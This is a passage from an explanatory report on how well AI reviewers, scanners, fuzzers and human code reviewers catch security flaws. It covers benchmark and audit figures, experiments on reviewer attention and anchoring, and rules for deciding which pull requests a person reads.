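| Validated | The route accepts any number, the query ignores the customer, and similar pages check the owner | Blocks the change |
| Downgraded | A filter exists, but the code found so far doesn't show whether it covers the route | Comments |
| Rejected | The filter covers the route | Drops the finding |

If no findings remain after these checks, PRGuard approves the change. Because it also has an outcome between approving and blocking, PRGuard can diagnose a flaw correctly without blocking the change. Running on GPT-5.5, it identified every flaw in 37 changes that removed a protection, but supported only 26 with adequate evidence.

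On the 19 cases from project histories, GPT-5.5 identified 13 flaws from the diff alone and only one more with PRGuard's full procedure, but the number it supported with evidence rose from 6 to 12. Of the 12 flaws that consisted of a missing protection, the full system blocked every one that the diff-only version blocked, plus five more. Chen and colleagues give a one-sided p-value of 0.031 for this difference, but the two-sided value is 0.06. The two versions also differed in several ways, so the gain may come from the extra code rather than from checking the premises separately.

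Confirmation can't find a flaw that the model never proposed. The same model proposes and checks the candidate flaws, so it may repeat a misreading when it checks them.

### Theori's 8,827 detections

Theori's scan of 28 AI-built applications shows how misleading a funnel can be. The totals are in Xint's report:

| Stage | 27 small applications | Large application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw detections | 2,160 | 6,667 | 8,827 |
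| Distinct findings | 260 | 253 | 513 |
| Verified findings | 196 | 238 | 434 |

Only 4.9% of the detections ended up as verified findings, mainly because the scanner reported the same findings repeatedly. Of the 8,393 detections that dropped out, 8,314 were duplicates, and the scanner reported each distinct finding in the large application about 26 times on average. The other 95% is therefore not the scanner's error rate, because repeated reports of a real flaw are still correct.

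Verification removed the other 79 of the 513 distinct findings, or 15%. It removed 25% in the small applications and 6% in the large one. If verification was right about all 513, the scanner's precision was 85%, but some of the 79 could be real flaws that the researchers couldn't demonstrate. The 15% isn't a false positive rate, because calculating that would require knowing how much safe code the scanner examined and how much of it the scanner flagged.

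The report is also inconsistent about what "verified" means. One page describes the 434 findings as proven exploitable by proofs of concept, and Help Net Security repeated this. But the caveats describe them as "not exploit-proven" because the researchers checked them against the source code without running live exploits. The safer interpretation is that they are flaws confirmed by reading the code. The caveats also list the share removed as non-exploitable as about 4% in both groups, which doesn't match the table.

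One researcher scanned the applications, checked the findings and sorted them in a week. Theori checked the findings itself, so an outside review of even 50 of them would be useful.

### Whole-repository audits in 2026

Companies have also used AI to search entire codebases for flaws that earlier reviewers missed. Mozilla fixed 271 security bugs in Firefox 150 that it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Mozilla later rated 180 of the bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. These ratings don't support SecurityWeek's earlier inference, based on the few public CVE credits, that many of the bugs were probably minor.

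Mozilla built its bug-finding system on the infrastructure it already used for automated testing. Each agent searched for a bug in one file and had to produce a test case that showed it. Earlier attempts, with older models that only read the code, had raised too many false alarms to be practical. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

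Anthropic's search of open-source software had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% (Anthropic, 2026). The firms started with the findings that looked serious, so this rate may not hold for the rest. The confirmed flaws also include some that someone had already reported and some that maintainers (the people who run these projects) are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that the firms had not checked, and knew of 629 fixes.

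A flaw can be real but less serious than the model rated it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 deserved one of those ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares published ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity also writes that the curl project received five reports and judged one a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three wrong.

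Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also doubts Anthropic's confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger showed more withdrawn entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws entries to replace them with edited versions.

In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to search open-source projects. Before a maintainer sees a security finding, the engineers reproduce it, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity. They do this because the models still produce many false positives, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases, with 679 fixes written and 472 accepted. These issues may include ordinary bugs, so the total is not a count of vulnerabilities.

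| Audit | Confirmed findings | Fixed | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | Over 100 people contributed code to the wider effort |
| Anthropic, open source | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 | Six outside firms, plus the maintainers |
| Trail of Bits, 72 codebases | 2,055 reported issues | 472 | A full week of an engineer's time per project |

How many confirmed findings get fixed depends partly on who does the work. Mozilla fixed the bugs in its own browser, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

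### Evidence of ability, but not of recall

These audits show that AI can find complex flaws. One 15-year-old Firefox bug depended on several distant parts of the browser interacting in an unusual way. Finding another required working out that a privileged process should not decode an image supplied by an untrusted one. Anthropic's public CVE records also include two authorisation flaws much like the one in the invoice page. In Temporal, users could manipulate workflows in another part of the same system, and in Gitea, a key for one repository gave access to others. But most of the public records are for memory errors, which are common in the C and C++ projects that Anthropic scanned and are the flaws that running the code confirms best.

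These results don't give a recall figure, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained. The 271 bugs could be most of those left in Firefox or a small part of them, and Mozilla expects to find more.

Two separate searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. Suppose one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The first search found 30 of the second's 50 flaws, so its recall is about 60%, which implies about 100 flaws in total. This assumes the searches miss flaws independently. AI models tend to miss the same ones, as SecPRBench showed, so the true total is probably higher and the recall lower.

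An audit also has advantages over a pull-request review, because it can spend days on old code and any flaw it finds is a success, whereas a reviewer may have minutes to find the one flaw in a particular change. Mozilla plans to scan patches as they arrive and expects this to work at least as well as scanning old code, but it has published no results. OpenAI has more relevant evidence. Its researchers found three flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and all three were fixed within days of being introduced. OpenAI doesn't report how many other new flaws the researchers missed.

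### What scanners and fuzzers add

A rule-based scanner applies the same rules to every line and gives the same result each time, which no current language model does reliably. It can also remain in a project's checks after an audit ends. Trail of Bits added a scanner for automated GitHub workflows at python.org and fixed everything it flagged. But a scanner can only find flaws it has rules for. Chen and colleagues compared PRGuard with CodeRabbit on 31 cases. CodeQL's standard security rules applied to 21 of those cases and found none of the target vulnerabilities.

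A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, which already provides much of the confirmation. But fuzzers have trouble reaching unusual states. They missed a Firefox bug for years because triggering it required a table with more than 65,535 rows and one special setting. Mozilla's AI system worked out those conditions from the code. Fuzzers also won't detect an invoice page that sends a customer someone else's invoice, because the program doesn't crash, unless somebody writes a test that checks who owns the invoice.

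AI can reduce the work of setting up a fuzzer. OpenAI's security model GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing system for a heavily reviewed C library in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that an expert would have needed two to three weeks. The firm's engineers also had Codex write the code to run different implementations of the same standard on identical inputs. If the outputs differ, that suggests at least one implementation is wrong, even if nobody has written down the correct answer. This method misses mistakes that all the implementations share.

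A confirmed flaw can also guide the next search. Trail of Bits built a system that takes a past CVE, extracts the underlying mistake and looks for it elsewhere. Every Rust bug the team submitted came from this kind of search, according to its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026). After confirming the invoice flaw, the shop could likewise check every other customer page that calls a helper written for staff.

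## What human reviewers catch, alone and with AI findings

After the AI reviewer and the scanners have run, a colleague is supposed to read the invoice page before anyone merges it. Many teams rely on that colleague to notice what the tools missed. Researchers can measure how often people notice a flaw by planting one in a change, giving the change to many developers, and counting how many report it.

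In an early experiment in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including the type of injection flaw in the first version of the invoice page. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers didn't reliably do better.

### A familiar flaw and a missing check

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a Java change of about 140 lines that let a company manage its employees' holidays. The researchers gave each participant one of two versions of the change and didn't mention security.

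The first version pasted an employee's number into a database command, as the original invoice page did with the invoice number. The second accepted an amount without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number. This missing check was easier to catch than the missing ownership check, because the change itself contained everything a reviewer needed.

After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let those who had missed it look again:

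| | Injection flaw | Missing range check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it without a warning | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues summarise the first result by saying that developers were seven times more likely to find the injection flaw. But seven is a ratio of odds, and the odds are the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. The share of reviewers who found the injection flaw was about three times as large.

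Lack of effort doesn't explain the gap, because both versions also contained an ordinary bug, and the group with the missing range check found that bug slightly more often than the other group (56% against 49%). Participants who caught the injection flaw often said that it was common and easy to notice, and some had seen it before. The missing range check has no textbook example, so reviewers had to imagine what a dishonest user might type.

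Two thirds of the people whose change had the missing range check never found that vulnerability, even after a warning that the change contained one. Real reviewers never get such a warning, so these results are probably close to the best that similar people could do. Eight of the explanations for missing the range check came from people who had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. AI reviewers made a similar mistake in most of their misses on SecPRBench.

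The participants were volunteers who had never seen the code before. The researchers chose unfamiliar code so that nobody would have an advantage. This makes the comparison between the flaws fair, but it also excludes knowledge of the project, the main thing a colleague could add to an AI review. For example, somebody at the shop may remember that only accounts staff used `load_invoice` until now. The experiment therefore measures how well developers read unfamiliar code, and probably understates what a person who knows the project would notice.

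### Asking reviewers to look for security

Some participants in that experiment missed the flaw because they were looking for other things. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a simple request would change that. Its 150 participants reviewed a code change with two flaws. It wrote sensitive information into an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

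One group got no special instructions. The researchers told a second group that they were interested in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability to read. Two more groups got the second group's instructions and a checklist. One group's checklist was a general one based on a widely used security guide, and the other's had only the seven items that mattered for this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the exposed information | Found the weak password protection |
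|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The published claim that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability is also based on an odds ratio. Among reviewers without instructions, 8 of 33 (24%) found at least one of the flaws, compared with 84 of 117 (72%) in the other three groups combined. Tripling the share is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions.

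The researchers detected no benefit from the checklists, but groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a useful gain. For the weak password protection, the difference between the tailored checklist and the plain request was 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −13 to +28. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 thought it had helped. Some described going back to a line they had passed over. Others had already seen the flaw, or didn't know that MD5 was weak, so a checklist item about weak encryption was of little use to them.

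It is less clear how many false alarms the request would cause. Every participant reviewed flawed code, so the experiment can't show how the instructed reviewers would have treated a safe change. In Shahriar and colleagues' test, alarming context made most language models flag more safe code too, and people might respond similarly to an instruction. In the 2013 experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Still, a greater tendency to report problems can't fully explain the instructed reviewers' results, because participants had to point to specific flaws, and only one in 33 had mentioned the exposed information without being asked.

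The effect might also fade. Each participant read the instructions once and reviewed one change, but a developer at the shop would see the same reminder on every pull request for years.

Developers seem to know that security matters without thinking of it as part of an ordinary review. In the survey *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), few developers named security as something they look for until the researchers mentioned it, and then many said they always consider it. In *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, 124 freelance developers reviewed code after the researchers tried to make them think of themselves in one of three roles. The roles made no significant difference, and attention to security was intermittent in all of them.

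Some reviewers assume that somebody else is checking security. Three of the uninstructed participants in *Less is More* said that finding the weak password protection wasn't their job, and one expected "some separate security assessment". An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request looks like one, so it could make this assumption more common. The experiment didn't test this because it involved no AI.

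### What reviewers missed in a real project

Experiments on reviewers who don't know the code don't show how well reviewers do on their own projects. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied this in Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, where other developers must approve every change. They compared 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security flaw with 374 in which a flaw got through.

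| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 | 72% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Missing or faulty input validation | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 | 5% |

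The researchers found the caught flaws by searching review comments for 105 words associated with security, and the missed ones through the project's bug tracker, so these percentages aren't detection rates. A wider search for either kind of flaw would have changed every figure in the last column.

The search method also affects the comparison between types. The word list included the names of several dangerous functions, such as `strcpy`, so comments about them were easy to find. A dangerous function that reviewers overlooked was counted as missed only if somebody later recorded it as a security defect. The 100% in the first row may therefore reflect the search method as much as the reviewers' skill.

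The broad pattern is more believable, because the differences are large and make sense. Reviewers mostly caught flaws they could recognise from a few lines, and mostly missed flaws that depended on how a larger part of the program worked or on what happened when it ran. AI reviewers have similar trouble. The invoice page's missing ownership check belongs in the row for access control, where 58 of the 66 flaws had got past a reviewer.

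An AI reviewer may complement a human reviewer better on memory-safety errors than on access rules. Human reviewers at Chromium OS had missed nearly all the sampled cases of code using a resource after its release, which is one of the most common memory-safety errors. On SecPRBench, the eight models found an average of 73% of memory-safety flaws. The projects and the ways of choosing cases differ too much to compare the two figures directly.

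Paul and colleagues also modeled statistically which reviews caught the flaw. Reviewers were more likely to miss it when a change touched more directories, and this was the strongest predictor in the model. Yang and colleagues found something similar in AI reviewers, whose recall fell as the number of files increased. A change that is too spread out for an AI reviewer is therefore likely to be hard for a human reviewer too.

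Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss a flaw, but those who had done a larger share of the past reviews of the same file were more likely to catch it. Knowing the file may matter more than general practice. The most experienced reviewers may also get the hardest changes, or have the least time for each one. Adding reviewers made no significant difference.

Longer reviews caught more flaws, but this doesn't show that forcing reviewers to slow down would help. When a reviewer finds a flaw, the author has to fix it and the reviewer has to look again, which makes the review longer.

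### Concerns that reviewers raised but authors didn't fix

Finding a flaw doesn't remove it from the code. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, followed what happened after reviewers raised a security concern in two open-source projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. From 135,560 review comments, they ranked those most likely to concern security, read more than 6,000, and identified 311 separate concerns. They could trace the outcome of 309:

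| Outcome | OpenSSL | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| Author fixed it in the same pull request | 70 | 45 |
| Author tried to fix it, but the project didn't accept the change | 8 | 3 |
| Author or reviewer agreed to fix it in another pull request | 20 | 22 |
| Discussion ended without agreement | 36 | 22 |
| Participants dismissed it as mistaken or as a design choice | 49 | 18 |
| Nobody followed it up | 5 | 11 |

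Pull request authors fixed 37% of the concerns in each project. Some of the others needed no fix because the reviewer was wrong. Even excluding dismissed concerns, just under half were fixed in the same pull request.

Some unfixed concerns never reach the released program because the project abandons the change. But between 6% and 9% of the concerns, depending on the project, ended with the change merged while the discussion was unresolved. Promises to fix something later were also risky, because about half of the pull requests with such a promise were merged and Charoenwet and colleagues couldn't confirm that every later fix took place.

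These concerns were about weaknesses that might lead to a vulnerability, and few of the reviewers had a proof of concept. A code author might take a concern more seriously if it came with a demonstration, such as a request that returns another customer's invoice.

The same study compared the concerns reviewers raised with the vulnerabilities each project later published. Errors in handling memory buffers and errors in handling resources each made up 17% to 29% of the vulnerabilities but only 4% to 9% of the concerns. Reviewers may overlook such errors, but part of the mismatch would arise even with good reviewers, because the types they catch best should be rarer among published vulnerabilities.

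Security comments are generally uncommon in code review. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) examined 20,995 comments selected for containing words that might relate to security, from four projects in the OpenStack and Qt communities. Only 614, about 3%, raised a security matter. This figure doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many the changes contained.

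### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

All the results so far concern people reviewing without AI. The experiment closest to how a team would work with an AI reviewer is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 developers did 72 reviews across six projects in Python or Java. The researchers planted quality problems of the kind reviewers usually find. In some reviews, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT Plus and could discard its comments, reword them or add new ones.

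Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported significantly more low-severity problems, but they didn't find significantly more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. They tended to concentrate on the code ChatGPT had marked instead of searching the rest. This is a form of anchoring, in which the first information a person receives influences what they consider afterwards.

Anchoring can help. If the AI reviewer has marked the route that exposes the invoices, the colleague is better off looking there than reading the whole diff with equal care. The danger is that the colleague will miss flaws the AI reviewer didn't mark. The experiment showed that people shifted their attention towards the marked places, but it didn't establish that this made them miss serious problems elsewhere, since they found about as many of those as the people without ChatGPT did.

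With only 72 reviews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement or loss on serious problems. The problems were also general quality issues, so results for security flaws might differ. The experiment is nearly two years old, and a current model might mark more of the serious problems, which would make its marks more useful to follow. It might also be more persuasive, leading reviewers to search even less for themselves.

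The harm from anchoring probably depends on how the AI reviewer misses a flaw. On SecPRBench, the usual miss is a wrong comment in the right file, which would at least lead a reviewer to open that file. In Airbnb's test, the AI usually made no comment when it missed a flaw, so a reviewer who looks only where the AI has commented would have no reason to examine the change.

*Closing the Gap* (2024) studied an AI tool that detects and repairs vulnerabilities in the editor as developers write code. Professional developers tried it on their own projects. False alarms and repairs that didn't suit the code made it impractical for everyday work. Using real projects made the trial realistic, but nobody knew which flaws the code contained, and there was no comparison group without the tool. The study therefore can't show whether the tool helped developers find more serious flaws or save time, or whether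 it made them check unmarked code less carefully. The detection models date from 2024 or earlier, so the false alarms are weak evidence about a tool built on a 2026 model.

A third study, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), compared separate human and AI reviews of the same 240 pull requests. Researchers collected 739 comments in which human reviewers had suggested changes, then asked ChatGPT-4 to review the same code. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the people had, but found only 10% of the problems they had raised.

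On these pull requests, an AI review would have been a poor substitute for the human one, which supports the idea that people notice things an AI reviewer doesn't. However, the human comments served as the answer key, so the 10% figure reflects what the AI missed but not what the people missed. Human reviewers also often comment on taste and project conventions, which an outsider has little chance of guessing. Although the study was published in 2026, it used ChatGPT-4, which is several generations old, and the comments concerned quality in general. The result therefore doesn't show that people catch 90% of the vulnerabilities that a current AI reviewer misses.

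### Whether a person in the loop closes the gap

"A human reviews everything" can describe three different jobs. The colleague may have to reject the AI reviewer's false findings, make sure that somebody acts on the true ones, and find the flaws that the AI reviewer missed. A person could be good at the first and poor at the last. The evidence for each is quite different:

| Job | What researchers or companies have measured | What these results leave open |
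|---|---|---|
| Reject false findings | How many of an AI's findings specialists confirm | How often the specialists are right, and how well ordinary developers do this |
| Act on true findings | How often authors fix concerns that colleagues raise | How often authors fix true findings from an AI reviewer |
| Find what the AI missed | What people find without an AI review | What people find among the AI's misses after reading its review |

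The largest body of evidence on false findings comes from the six security firms that checked Anthropic's open-source findings. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, which measures the AI's precision only if the firms were right. Measuring the firms' own accuracy would require giving them findings already known to be true or false and counting their mistakes. The firms were also specialists hired for this work, whereas a developer's colleague reviews pull requests alongside other tasks.

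Rejecting a false finding can require as much knowledge as making a true one. For example, a reviewer may need to know that a shared filter already covers the invoice page. In *Less is More*, one participant missed the weak password protection because they expected another part of the software to configure it. The same assumption could lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct finding.

The evidence on whether developers act on true findings comes mostly from concerns raised by people. In OpenSSL and PHP, developers left many of their colleagues' concerns unfixed. Few of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects had led to a known fix, but volunteers who receive reports about old code are in a different position from a developer whose change is waiting for approval. Developers may take an AI's comment less seriously than a colleague's, or may find it easier to apply a correction when no colleague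 is involved. None of these studies compared how developers respond to AI and human comments.

The third job matters most to a team that wants human review to make up for the AI reviewer's misses, but it has the weakest evidence. The planted-flaw experiments show what people find unaided, but not how many of the AI reviewer's misses they would catch, and those flaws may be much harder to find. If a developer finds 65% of injection flaws and the AI reviewer finds nearly all of those same flaws, the developer adds almost nothing on injection. People also did poorly on missing access checks, where the AI reviewer needs the most help.

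Benchmarks such as SecPRBench can't fill this gap, because the flaws they contain had already got past whatever review the projects gave them. The high recall of the best models shows that an AI reviewer can catch flaws that people let through, but the data can't show whether people catch flaws that an AI reviewer misses.

There is good evidence that people miss many flaws on their own and that asking them to look for security problems helps. There is also some evidence that an AI's review steers their attention. None of these studies measured how often people find vulnerabilities that a current AI reviewer has missed, so a team has no basis yet for assuming that human review catches any particular share of them.

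### Who the human reviewer is

A pull request can also have a record of human review when no second person has looked at it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined pull requests in public GitHub projects and found that for 40.1% of those written by agents, the only person who looked was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for pull requests written by people was 21.5%.

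Whether that developer counts as a reviewer is debatable. She didn't type the code, so she may read it with fresh eyes. But she gave the agent its task, and she will still hold any wrong belief she had then when she reads the result. If she thinks a shared filter protects all invoice pages, she may not tell the agent to check ownership, and she may not notice afterwards that the check is missing. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests appear to get more independent review than human-written ones if such developers are counted as reviewers, and less if they aren't.

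They also found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for code written by people. The 14% is far lower than the 61% without a recorded review in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, though the two studies used different samples and definitions. Another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. More people could be reviewing agent-written code while each of them looks less carefully. Counting reviews can't show whether this is happening, because an approval after ten seconds looks much the same in the record as one after an hour.

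A deliberate flaw is harder for a human reviewer to catch, since its author may have written the change to look harmless. The experiments above used mistakes without a misleading explanation, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch deliberate flaws. In runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a maintainer refused malicious code, but one refusal can't establish how often maintainers would do the same.

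### Measuring it on a team's own reviewers

A team that has tested its AI reviewer already has most of the material it needs to test its developers. It can give each change containing a flaw the AI missed to several developers who haven't seen it. A randomly chosen half of them should also get the AI's comments. The difference between the two groups' detection rates measures how much anchoring on those comments affects whether developers find the flaws the AI missed. The test should also include fixed versions of the code, some with a false finding attached, to show whether developers reject the finding or start rewriting sound code.

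The developers shouldn't know that a change comes from the test, because people who expect a planted flaw will behave like the instructed groups in *Less is More*. The team should mix the test changes with ordinary ones and tell everyone beforehand that tests will happen at some point during the year. It also has to make sure nobody can merge a test change by accident.

The main obstacle is the number of reviews needed. If developers found 40% of the AI's misses without its comments and 20% with them, the team would need about 80 reviews in each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop. That is more than twice as many as in the whole ChatGPT experiment. A company with a dozen developers won't manage that quickly, but it can still learn something from a few cases by asking each developer afterwards which files they opened and why they stopped looking. Braz and colleagues similarly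 asked their participants to explain what they had missed.

In the meantime, the team can explicitly ask the colleague to consider security, and have them read the invoice page and write down any concerns before opening the AI's comments. That way, the comments can't influence where the colleague looks first. This order gives up any time the comments might have saved, but the developers who started from ChatGPT's review saved none. None of these experiments tested this order, so a team that adopts it should include it in its own comparison.

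## Deciding which changes a person must read

A team may not know what share of the AI reviewer's misses its developers would catch, but it can work out how much depends on that share. The combined recall of an AI reviewer and a person is:

```
R = r × a + (1 − r) × h
```

Here r is the AI's recall, a is the share of its correct findings that people act on, and h is the share of the AI's misses that the person finds. Suppose the AI finds three quarters of the flaws, so r = 0.75. The values of a and h below are also assumptions:

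| What people do | a | h | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every correct finding and catch many of the misses | 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Act on every correct finding but catch few of the misses | 1 | 0.10 | 0.775 |
| Dismiss a tenth of the correct findings and catch few of the misses | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

In the last case, the team would have done better with no human search, provided developers fixed everything the AI correctly reported. Out of every 100 flaws, wrong dismissals lose 7.5, and the person's own reading recovers only 2.5. The person would have to find 30% of the misses to break even. With an AI reviewer that finds 90% of the flaws, wrongly dismissing a tenth of its findings would cancel out catching 90% of its misses. A second opinion may therefore be worthwhile before anyone closes a finding.

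h has to be measured on flaws that the AI missed. Suppose a developer working alone finds 40 of 100 flaws and the AI finds 75. Then h is zero if all 40 are among the AI's 75, and 100% if the 40 include all 25 that the AI missed. The developer's general accuracy is 40% in both cases, so it is almost no help in estimating h. A low h seems more likely, because people and AI reviewers both have trouble finding missing checks and flaws that span many files.

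### Less reading time for each change

The formula assumes that a person reads every change, which is getting harder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and they reached that target ten months later.

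By then the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

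The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring about obvious breakage but much less so about security. An invoice page without an ownership check, for example, works normally for honest customers, so nobody would reverse the change until someone discovered the flaw. He et al. also caution that the company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller effects.

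Reviewers in public projects are also writing fewer comments per line of code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied the open-source repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, as they had in early 2024. But by June 2026 they were writing fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use.

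Developers merged 43.2 million pull requests a month on GitHub in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). Chen and colleagues cite figures showing nearly 130 million a month by August 2026. Agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, as @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) reports from GitHub's latest annual survey. Commits rose even faster, from 2.9 billion in August to 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026). These totals overstate the pressure on an ordinary team because they include personal projects that nobody was going to review, and more than half of the commits since June went to new repositories.

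### What a routing rule has to achieve

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human review. Any change with an unresolved finding needs a person anyway, to settle the finding. The harder choice concerns changes in which the AI reported nothing. If people read only some of these, the formula becomes:

```
R = r × a + (1 − r) × s × h
```

The new term, s, is the share of the AI's missed flaws that are in the changes people read. With r = 0.75, a = 1 and h = 0.40 as before, if people have time to read a fifth of the changes and pick them at random, s is about 0.2 and combined recall is 0.77. If a rule puts 60% of the missed flaws in that fifth, combined recall is 0.81, compared with 0.85 for reading everything. People with less to read might also read more carefully, which would raise h.

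None of these studies measured s for any rule, and He and colleagues say that how to allocate human attention is an open question. A team can roughly estimate s from its own history by listing past flaws that its AI reviewer missed. For each rule, it can then count how many of those flaws the rule would have sent to a person and calculate what share of all changes it would have sent.

The rules differ even on the invoice page in its three-file version, where the pull request adds one new route and the other two files stay as they were:

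| Rule: a person reads the change if | Does the invoice page go to a person? |
|---|---|
| It edits the login or payment folders | No |
| It adds a way to reach customers' records | Yes |
| It edits more than five files | No |
| Its author is new to the project | Only if she is |
| Two AI reviews disagree | Only if one of them reports the missing check |
| A random draw picks it | At whatever rate the team has set |

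### Sensitive code and changes to many files

A list of sensitive folders where a person must read every change is easy to set up, and GitHub already lets administrators limit Copilot's approvals to chosen file paths. But the dangerous code may be outside the files that a change edits. In the paused-run case from Chen and colleagues, the lookup that ignored the project was in older code. A rule based on what the new code can reach, such as customer records, money or permissions, would cover more of these flaws. Somebody would have to maintain that rule, perhaps by labelling the functions that return such data and searching for new callers.

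The main argument for this rule is that a mistake in such code does more damage. It is less clear that a person will find the mistake, since reviewers at Chromium OS missed most of the sampled access-control flaws. The rule should therefore require a reviewer who knows the code and has been explicitly asked to consider security.

Spread is a better-supported sign that the AI may have missed something, because recall on SecPRBench fell sharply as a flaw involved more files. Human reviewers also did worse on changes that touched more directories, so a rule based on spread sends people changes where h is probably low too. The rule also needs a high threshold. @IT reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests and 79% of the others change more than one file, so sending all of these to a person would hardly reduce how much people have to read.

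The number of files in the diff is also an imperfect proxy for the number a reader needs to understand the flaw. The flaw in the invoice page involves three files, though only one is in the diff. Asking authors to split large changes makes each part easier to read, and GitHub's new feature for submitting a change as a series of small pull requests had over 264,000 users within about two months. But splitting can put the new route and the helper that makes it dangerous in different pull requests, so somebody should still look at the whole series.

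### The author's history

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects approved AI-assisted changes from contributors with little ownership of the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. For changes written without AI, these contributors waited longer than core members.

Pull requests from high-volume accounts get even less human attention. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had each used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In some quarters, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, or about 40% when the comparison is limited to the same set of active repositories. Only 3% to 7% of these accounts' pull requests had any comments on the code, compared with 20% to 26% of everyone else's.

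Both studies measured scrutiny rather than flaws, so they show which changes nobody checks but not whether those changes are worse. Sending a newcomer's changes to a human reviewer is still reasonable, because a newcomer is less likely to know that only accounts staff used `load_invoice`. Letting trusted authors skip review is riskier. Someone who steals a trusted author's account would also skip review, and an experienced developer who hands work to an agent may not have read the result.

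The team should apply this rule outside the AI reviewer, because Shahriar and colleagues found that an author's reputation mostly changes how much code a model flags.

### Disagreement between reviews

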